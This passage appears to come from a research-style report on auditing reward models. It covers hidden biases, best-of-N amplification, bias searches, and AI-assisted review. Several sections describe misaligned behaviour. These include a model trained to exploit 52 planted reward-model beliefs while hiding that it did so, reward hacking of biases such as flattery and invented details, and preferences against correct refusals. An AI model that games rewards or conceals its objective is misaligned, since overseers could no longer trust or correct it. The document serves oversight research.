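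Suppose a reward model's score depends on two features. Half of all responses open with a clear answer, which adds 1 point, and one response in 1,000 contains an odd phrase, which adds 5 points. A common way to rank features is by how much each contributes to the variance of the scores, which is their mean squared distance from the average. If a feature appears in a fraction p of responses, independently of the other feature, and adds b points, it contributes

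p × (1 − p) × b²

The clear answer contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The odd phrase contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 25, or about 0.025, so it ranks lower, with a tenth of the contribution.

A summary that mentions only the clear answer therefore accounts for 91% of the variance. Omitting the phrase barely lowers reconstruction accuracy, because only about two pairs in 1,000 have the phrase in one response and not the other.

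Suppose a developer generates 1,000 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-N sampling. The chance that none contains the phrase is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the developer keeps a response with the phrase, because responses with it score at least 5 and the others score at most 1.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that the winner contains the phrase |
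|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring outputs, so a rare habit can become common, as the goblins did. A feature's importance in training can therefore be very different from its importance on typical data.

The bonus has to be large compared with everything else that affects the score. If other features give the scores a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 1,000 ordinary responses will be about 3.2 points above average. An otherwise ordinary response containing the phrase would usually beat it with a bonus of 5, but not with a bonus of 2. The language model also has to produce the phrase occasionally. Wang and colleagues, who found the preference for lists in how-to guides, note that a language model may never learn some of a reward model's biases because they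 involve text it would hardly ever write, and that it is hard to predict which biases will emerge in training.

### Averages that hide a weakness

An average can also hide a common weakness. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, has an easy part, where the better response has the more elaborate style, and a hard part, where the worse response does. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports results for the reward model FsfairX with and without a correction that estimates how much of each score comes from length and subtracts it.

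| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX with length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

After the correction, the reward model did badly when style favoured the right response, rather than when it favoured the wrong one. The average does not show this change.

Newer reward models can do well on both parts. In the *RM-Bench* results collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), scores on the hard part range from 42.1% for an older Skywork model to 93.5% for a later Skywork model trained on many more preference pairs.

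Even the direction of a preference can depend on how it is averaged. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. Across the benchmark, that model's scores correlated with response length at 0.27, which suggests that it favours longer responses. But when the researchers lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477, several of the newer reward models became less likely to rank the correct solution above a wrong one.

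Both results can be true, since longer responses may often be better in other ways. A reviewer who read only "it favours longer responses" would expect padding to raise the score, but on these problems padding lowered it. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers had overcorrected for the well-known bias towards length.

### Known biases that persist

Other known biases remain in current reward models. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the five models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge.

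To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They also tended to favour options in particular positions in a list and text that resembled the writing of particular language models.

A summary could easily omit the preference for a particular model's writing, because on average it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how responses ranked. For some language models, though, it accounted for between 4% and 16%. Even if the summary included this preference, a label such as "sounds like Qwen" would mean little to most reviewers.

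Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias from the reward models' internal numbers. For hedging, they averaged those numbers separately over hedged and direct answers, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the component along that difference from each new response's numbers. The method reduced the length, hedging and position biases with little loss of general accuracy.

The attempt to reduce flattery didn't work, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right. A single weight for "agrees with the user" in a summary would have a similar problem. It would combine a useful preference with a harmful one, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the weight how strong each one was.

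### Faults that short summaries have exposed

Simplification can also make a fault stand out. For example, *What's In My Human Feedback?* found a preference against refusals in votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). The feature occurs in 16% of the data, and refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points.

When the researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found responses that correctly refused toxic requests and often lost to unsafe ones. Someone reading the votes one at a time might take each loss for an isolated bad judgment, but the summary showed the pattern in one line with a large number next to it.

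The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, which is still less than half. Guessing would get 25%, so training on the original votes had led the reward model to score unsafe responses higher. The change did not clearly harm its other abilities.

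Reversing labels also changed the site's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The comparison list from inverse constitutional AI doesn't include this fault, even though it was easy to keep in a summary. The fault was strong and common, and other researchers had already noticed that training on these votes made models less safe.

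He and colleagues used RewardExplainer to look for faults in RM-Mistral-7B. From only 50 pairs of responses, they identified six suspect preferences:

- padding that adds words but no substance
- formal or technical language that makes ordinary content seem expert
- repetition of details the user has already given
- related topics that the user didn't ask about
- wording that is more definite than the evidence supports
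- precise ranges of uncertainty that make an answer seem careful

To see whether the list was useful, they wrote these behaviours into rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep ranking those responses lower. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the list. The list made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, a test of bias, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with the list and to 70.1% with ordinary data.

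Like the 70 pairs behind the short rubric described earlier, 50 pairs can reveal common habits but will probably miss a rare one.

### Searching for faults nobody suspects

Explanations may be least useful for faults that the reader doesn't already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on planted signals. Attributions and other explanations were ineffective at revealing these signals to someone who didn't know what to look for, especially signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not.

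An automated search can test many more suspected features than a person can. In Wang and colleagues' search, a language model reads responses and their scores, then proposes features the reward model might favour. Each feature goes through add-and-remove tests like those for RewardExplainer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judges whether the response is better with or without it. The program keeps the features that raise the reward model's score but make the response worse in Claude's judgement, prompts for variations on them, and repeats the process.

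The team ran this search on a leading Skywork reward model with 20 conversation topics. The search produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words when users asked for opinions about politics. The search found it after a typo in one of the sampled responses led it to try spelling mistakes first. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91 and triple spaces by 0.41. A person would be unlikely to put triple spaces on a list of attributes to test, and the search might not have found them without the typo.

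Another, more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that never happened: the reward model favoured unsourced quotations from officials. The researchers wrote a broader description, covering any invented but plausible detail, and found that such details raised the score by 2.52 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model would prefer a response with such details about 93% of the time. The judge preferred the invented details in only 16% of comparisons. The search had found a real fault but described only one case of it, so a reviewer who read only that description would have underestimated the problem.

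Wang and colleagues tested what the search might miss by planting preferences for three known features, such as opening with "Sure". The first step could suggest the right feature even when random noise in the scores nearly hid its effect, but it did much worse when very few or nearly all of the sampled responses had the feature. The search is therefore good at finding weak preferences for common features, but may miss a strong preference for a rare one. Varying the candidates helps with some rare features, such as the triple spaces.

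A search of the data alone can also report faults that a model never learned. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose superficial patterns as small programs, so a computer can check exactly which examples contain each one. They keep the patterns that predict labels in two separate parts of the data, then edit each pattern out and see whether a trained model's prediction changes.

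When judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, one language model relied on nine of the ten patterns, while a second relied on only six. When judging whether reviews were positive or negative, the tested model relied on none. A reviewer who saw only the list of patterns in the data would have thought all these models had the same faults. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the data search to RewardBench 2 and found patterns linked to its labels, but didn't test whether a reward model relied on them.

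### An audit with 52 planted beliefs

Nobody knows how many faults these searches of real reward models missed, because nobody has a complete list. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues created a list of 52 reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate even where it makes no sense, and trained a language model on invented documents describing them. Further training taught the model to act on these beliefs and to hide that it was doing so.

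Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its developers had trained it to do. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of them detected the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) put the effort at tens of researcher-hours.

The teams investigated a language model that tried to get high scores from reward models, not a reward model itself. But their task was close to a reviewer's, since they had to work out a system's objective without knowing what to look for.

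*Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that outside reviewers can't detect the objective from the responses alone because the biases are fictional. A reader might well notice chocolate in an unsuitable recipe but would have no reason to connect it with unnecessary decimal places or the atomic numbers of metals.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from a public Llama model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Later training taught it to exploit all but five of its beliefs about reward models, but it also acted on those five. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models favour, as well as a set of separate habits.

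A single feature in a sparse autoencoder was active when the model acted on many different beliefs, including when it gave a country's population, added a decimal place, recommended a film or encouraged people to vote. In ordinary conversations with the original Llama model, however, the same feature mostly responded to technical and scientific text.

A label based on those conversations would probably have been "technical content", which would have given a reviewer no reason to look closer. The feature survived the simplification, but its label might not have conveyed what it meant. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

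### Recovering a theme and recovering every item

Kocher and colleagues tested a method that needs much less compute on this replication. Diff Mining compares a trained model with the model it started from, using ordinary text unrelated to the training. At each position in the text, both models score every possible next token. The program lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how many lists each token appears in. By default, it uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages, which makes 30,000 lists.

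The result is a ranked list of tokens. The table shows some of them with the planted beliefs that the researchers matched to them.

| Rank | Token | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | The general theme |
| 5 | Kotlin | They penalise nullable types in code written in Kotlin |
| 8 | chocolate | They favour chocolate in recipes, even when it is inappropriate |
| 12 | decimal | They favour numbers with at least one decimal place |
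| 24 | math | They favour telling users that maths can be difficult |

Several of the highest-ranked tokens were versions of "AI", which points to the subject the beliefs shared. Other tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. An auditor could read the list in under a minute, and Kocher and colleagues reasonably recommend it as one of the first steps in an audit.

Finding a related token is much easier than recovering the belief, though. The researchers had the list of beliefs and could look for matches. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to test Kotlin code, but not that the model avoids nullable types. "Math" wouldn't suggest reassurance, and "AI" is too broad to show that the model is trying to please reward models.

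The tokens the method found also depended on the text used. With Spanish or multilingual text, it found colour words, which matched a belief that reward models favour them in Spanish responses. With mathematics problems, it found a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web pages could have missed both.

A theme is a good substitute for a list of behaviours when the behaviours follow from it, as they often do with flattery. But nobody could work out from "it does what it thinks reward models favour" that the model adds chocolate to recipes, because the planted beliefs are arbitrary. A reviewer who knew only the theme would have enough reason to reject the model, but couldn't predict what it would put in a recipe or check that retraining had removed every habit.

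The difficult part in this case is finding the 52 beliefs. At about 20 words each, a reviewer could read them all in around four and a half minutes, so attention is not the main obstacle.

### How many faults remain?

The successes are a good reason to simplify, since the preference against refusals was much easier to see in a list of 32 features than in the votes.

But a list of the faults that a method found doesn't show how many it missed. The 10 biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed could be most of that reward model's faults or a small fraction of them. These biases came from 7 of the 20 topics. The researchers doubt that they found every bias, but they think they probably didn't miss any that were both obvious and widespread.

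A developer can estimate how many faults a search has missed by planting some beforehand. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults in a reward model, and the search finds 15 of them along with 9 that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the search catches about 75% of faults, so the reward model probably had about 12 faults of its own, of which about 3 are still undiscovered.

The weak point is the assumption that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. A developer will tend to plant faults that are easy to describe and appear often enough to test. If the real faults are rarer, more than 3 remain. Planted faults can also leave unusually clear traces. Kocher and colleagues describe earlier work arguing that models trained on one narrow subject are too easy to detect to make realistic tests. Diff Mining still beat the earlier method when they mixed the training material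 with twice as much ordinary text, but this tested diluted training rather than a fault that arose by accident.

A more useful test would plant faults that are rare in typical data but have a large effect on the score, like the odd phrase worth 5 points. A summary could miss all of them and still predict the reward model's ordinary choices almost perfectly.

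## How can more of an objective be made to fit?

Most of the summaries described so far leave out parts of the objective. A developer can sometimes avoid this by rewriting the objective in a simpler form that specifies the same behaviour, or by training it to be readable. If neither works, the developer can still help the reviewer use their time better.

### Rewriting a reward without changing what it asks for

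Potential shaping can make a reward function look complicated without affecting behaviour, as in the earlier grid example. Suppose a corridor has four squares, and the only reward is 1 point for moving from square 3 to the exit at square 4. The right-hand column shows the same objective after shaping with potentials of 0, 3, 1 and 0 for squares 1 to 4, with no discounting of later rewards.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
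|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 (exit) | 1 | 0 |

Walking from square 1 to the exit earns 1 point in both versions, but in the shaped one square 2 looks like the aim.

Jenner and Gleave start from a reward like the shaped one and search for an equivalent that is easier to read. Their program adjusts the potentials to minimise a proxy for reading difficulty. One proxy is the average size of the rewards, ignoring their signs, which is low when most moves earn nothing. It is 2 for the shaped rewards in the table and 0.2 for the original ones, so the original ones count as easier to read. Another proxy is the average change in reward from one move to the next, which is low when rewards vary smoothly. Neither covers everything that makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the reviewer the version that minimises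 each.

They tested this on a grid of 100 squares with a reward of 1 at a goal. They disguised the reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and each time the program recovered something close to the original. It helped much less with rewards that another program had learned from simulated comparisons or demonstrations. Processing tended to make the goal stand out a little more in the rewards learned from comparisons, but these were still hard to understand.

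In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the method made learned rewards noticeably simpler. It helped most when the simulated labellers had given credit for partial progress, as people often do. Some noise remained, and Jenner and Gleave think it reflects real errors in the learned reward, because the method could remove simple shaping from the true reward without leaving any noise. So if a learned reward still looks noisy after being simplified, a reviewer has some reason to suspect errors in the objective itself, not just a problem with how it is displayed.

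The evidence is a set of plots from small simulated tasks, and readers were not tested on whether they understood the simpler versions better. Two equivalent rewards can also differ in how easy they are to learn from, so a system trained on the original may not behave as the simplified version suggests. For language reward models, the method could only remove a constant shift for each prompt, which wouldn't make the network's features easier to read.

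### Training an objective in readable parts

A mixture-of-experts reward model contains several small scorers, called experts, and a router that weights them differently for each prompt. The weights add up to 1, and the score is

r(x, y) = π₁(x)r₁(x, y) + π₂(x)r₂(x, y) + … + π_K(x)r_K(x, y)

where π₁(x) is the first expert's weight for prompt x and r₁(x, y) is its score for response y. If each expert handled a recognisable kind of prompt, a reviewer could read about one expert at a time. Ordinary training doesn't produce this. The router gives all the experts nearly equal weight, and the experts behave much alike.

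In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues kept the same design and added three penalties during training. The first two discourage the router from spreading a prompt across many experts and from underusing some experts. The third discourages experts from having correlated preferences between responses.

Models with five experts were trained on answers to Reddit questions from four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without category labels. An expert's purity is the share of its 50 most heavily weighted test prompts that belong to its main category.

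| | Ordinary training | With the three penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Categories with at least one expert | 67% | 100% |
| Expert's lead over the average expert in its category | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Accuracy on preference labels | 72.9% | 70.2% |

When someone asked whether to leave crushed garlic for ten minutes before cooking it, the router gave the cooking expert 88% of the weight. The penalties lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, mostly on academic and professional questions, where the best expert often didn't get the most weight. On a broader dataset, with 20 experts, they lowered accuracy by only 1 point.

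The result depends on the strength of the penalties. In single runs with all three switched on, purity ranged from 47% to 92%, and in the 92% run the router relied mostly on one expert. So high purity by itself doesn't show that training has divided the objective into useful parts.

Wang and colleagues also asked five people with degrees in computing or linguistics to rate the experts on a scale of 1 to 5. For each expert, the raters judged how well ten prompts belonged together, then judged a written description of the group. They rated the prompts significantly more coherent with the penalties than without. They also rated the descriptions higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

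### When an expert is active and what it rewards

One of the 20 experts is described as "requests assistance with illegal, harmful, or sexually explicit activities". A reviewer can learn from this when the expert has influence, but not whether it favours a refusal or a helpful answer, which is what the reviewer most needs to know. The router's only input is the prompt, so a description based on the router's weights can't show which response the expert favours.

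A reviewer who looks only at the weights can also misjudge which expert has the most effect. Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.8 and scores two responses 0.1 apart, while expert B has a weight of 0.2 and scores them 2 apart. A contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the gap between the final scores. B contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is five times as much, even though it has a quarter of A's weight.

The same group therefore switched from weights to contributions in *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026). For each expert, they picked the ten pairs of responses to which it contributed most. They gave a language model these pairs with their prompts, told it which response the expert favoured in each, and had it describe the pattern. They also applied the training penalties to contributions instead of weights.

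On Reddit data, the new descriptions had a correlation of 0.42 with the experts' contributions to unseen pairs. The earlier method's descriptions had a correlation of 0.34 with the weights they were meant to explain. On the pairs where an expert contributed most, its choice matched the whole model's 93% of the time, compared with 62% for the earlier method. Some of that agreement is automatic, because a large contribution moves the final score toward the expert's choice.

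A stricter test is to remove the expert and see whether the model's choice changes. The choice changed on only about 7% of the pairs where the expert contributed most, and on about 1% in another dataset. The other experts would usually have produced the same choice without it, so a reviewer can't treat one expert's description as the reason for a decision. The experts are also only the last step, and the 3-billion-parameter network beneath them is as hard to read as before.

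### Choosing what the reviewer reads

If neither approach works for an objective, a developer can provide an overview with detail underneath, though Anik and Bunt found that this arrangement did not effectively reduce workload. The developer also has to decide which details are worth the reviewer's time.

A random sample shows what is common, but not necessarily what training will amplify. The earlier reward model gives 5 points for an odd phrase found in one response in 1,000. A reviewer who reads 200 random responses has about an 18% chance of seeing the phrase at all. If 100 of those 200 are replaced with winners, each the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses to a prompt, about 63 of the winners will contain the phrase. A computer has to score 100,000 responses to find the winners.

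The random half is still necessary because the winners don't show how often anything occurs in ordinary use. Adding some of the lowest-scoring responses would help reveal unreasonable penalties.

Some researchers search finished AI systems in a similar way. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann describes how the research organisation Transluce trains AI investigators to find situations that lead a model to behave in a specified way, such as encouraging self-harm. Because these behaviours are very rare, an investigator trained by trial and error seldom gets any reward, so Transluce devised a smoother one. Schwettmann adds that finding such a situation doesn't show how likely it is to arise in real use, and that estimating this requires data from users or realistic simulations of them.

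### Dividing the work between reviewers

Several reviewers can cover more material than one, but conflicts between parts assigned to different reviewers may go unnoticed. If five reviewers split a list of 30 principles evenly, each can compare the 15 pairs among their six principles. Together they cover 75 of the 435 possible pairs, which leaves 360 unchecked.

One remedy is to keep the five groups of six principles and give each reviewer two groups. Ten reviewers can then cover every pair of groups, and so every pair of principles. But each reviewer reads 12 principles, so the total reading rises from 30 principles to 120.

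Several reviewers can also check the same material independently. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time, but it took several times as much work per sentence.

Dividing a single judgment into smaller questions is riskier. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a language model split difficult questions into subtasks and give people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 10 points on a test of factual search and by 25 points on questions about long texts, although the samples were small. The method made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suggest that the subtasks covered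 what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A review of an objective could fail in the same way if each reviewer checks one feature and nobody considers the features together.

### Letting an AI read first

An AI assistant can read far more than a person and pass on only what seems to need attention. Jain and colleagues argue for combining AI and human review, based on experiments with 1,918 of the Gemini sentences. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human majority. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed.

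On the 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Having people judge those sentences, only 15% of the total, therefore produced about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then compared nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only one significantly improved on working unaided, and it showed people the AI's search results and quotations from web pages without its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not significantly lower it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but they followed it when it was wrong. With evidence alone and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

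Part of that last gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. By a later round, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them worse. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the benefit could be smaller on new sentences.

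Later studies of harder and more varied tasks have been less encouraging. Xu and colleagues combined people's answers with an AI's and scored only 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was too similar for its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive conversations, with judgments from 416 people. The majority vote of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

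Help from Sonnet made people's mistakes more like Sonnet's. Without help, the human majority was right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. This fell to 20.6% when people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden Sonnet's ranking, yet people rarely picked a correct alternative when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, so it didn't show that people were correcting fewer of Sonnet's errors. The rules for choosing between human and AI answers did no better on average than the better of the two alone.

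Shi and colleagues recommend assistance that shows evidence without an answer as a promising starting point, but they did not test it. In a review, the assistant would present surprising pairs of responses with their scores, and the reviewer would write down what the reward model seems to favour before reading the assistant's opinion. None of the three studies tested this on a learned objective.

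### Checking the assistant's report

The obvious objection to using an assistant is that it also compresses what it reads. If it reads 100,000 scored responses and reports 15 findings, the reviewer has to trust that it was right to leave out the rest. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may also share blind spots with the systems they monitor.

The usual reply is that a reviewer can spot-check the report. If the assistant writes that adding a list to a particular how-to guide raises its score by 2 points, the reviewer can add the list and score the guide again.

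Suppose the assistant's full report contains 1,000 such claims, and the reviewer checks 60 at random and finds none wrong. If a fraction p of all the claims were wrong, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)^60. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the claims are wrong. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Dividing 3 by the number of checks approximates the formula and here gives 5%.

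That still allows up to about 49 wrong claims in the report. To bring the limit below 1%, the reviewer would have to check 299 claims without finding an error. At five minutes each, this would take about 25 hours instead of 5.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every wrong claim they check. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

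It also assumes a single attempt. Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents sometimes sample the ones it set aside, resume the search if the sample contains anything relevant, and repeat until a sample contains nothing relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) cites an analysis of how this practice fails. If 5% of an assistant's claims are wrong, a check of 60 claims has about a 5% chance of finding no errors. But if the developer produces ten reports of the same quality and has each one checked, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%.

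A more basic limitation is that checking a report's claims can't reveal what the report omits. All 1,000 claims could be true even if the report leaves out a reward for flattering users who are in danger.

To look for omissions, the reviewer has to sample what the assistant read but did not report. Lawyers measure such omissions by elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

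A reviewer who reads 60 unreported responses has about a 6% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one response in 1,000. Reading 2,399 responses raises the chance to about 91%, but the reviewer could expect to see only two or three examples, as with a week of reading preference pairs, and might not notice a pattern.
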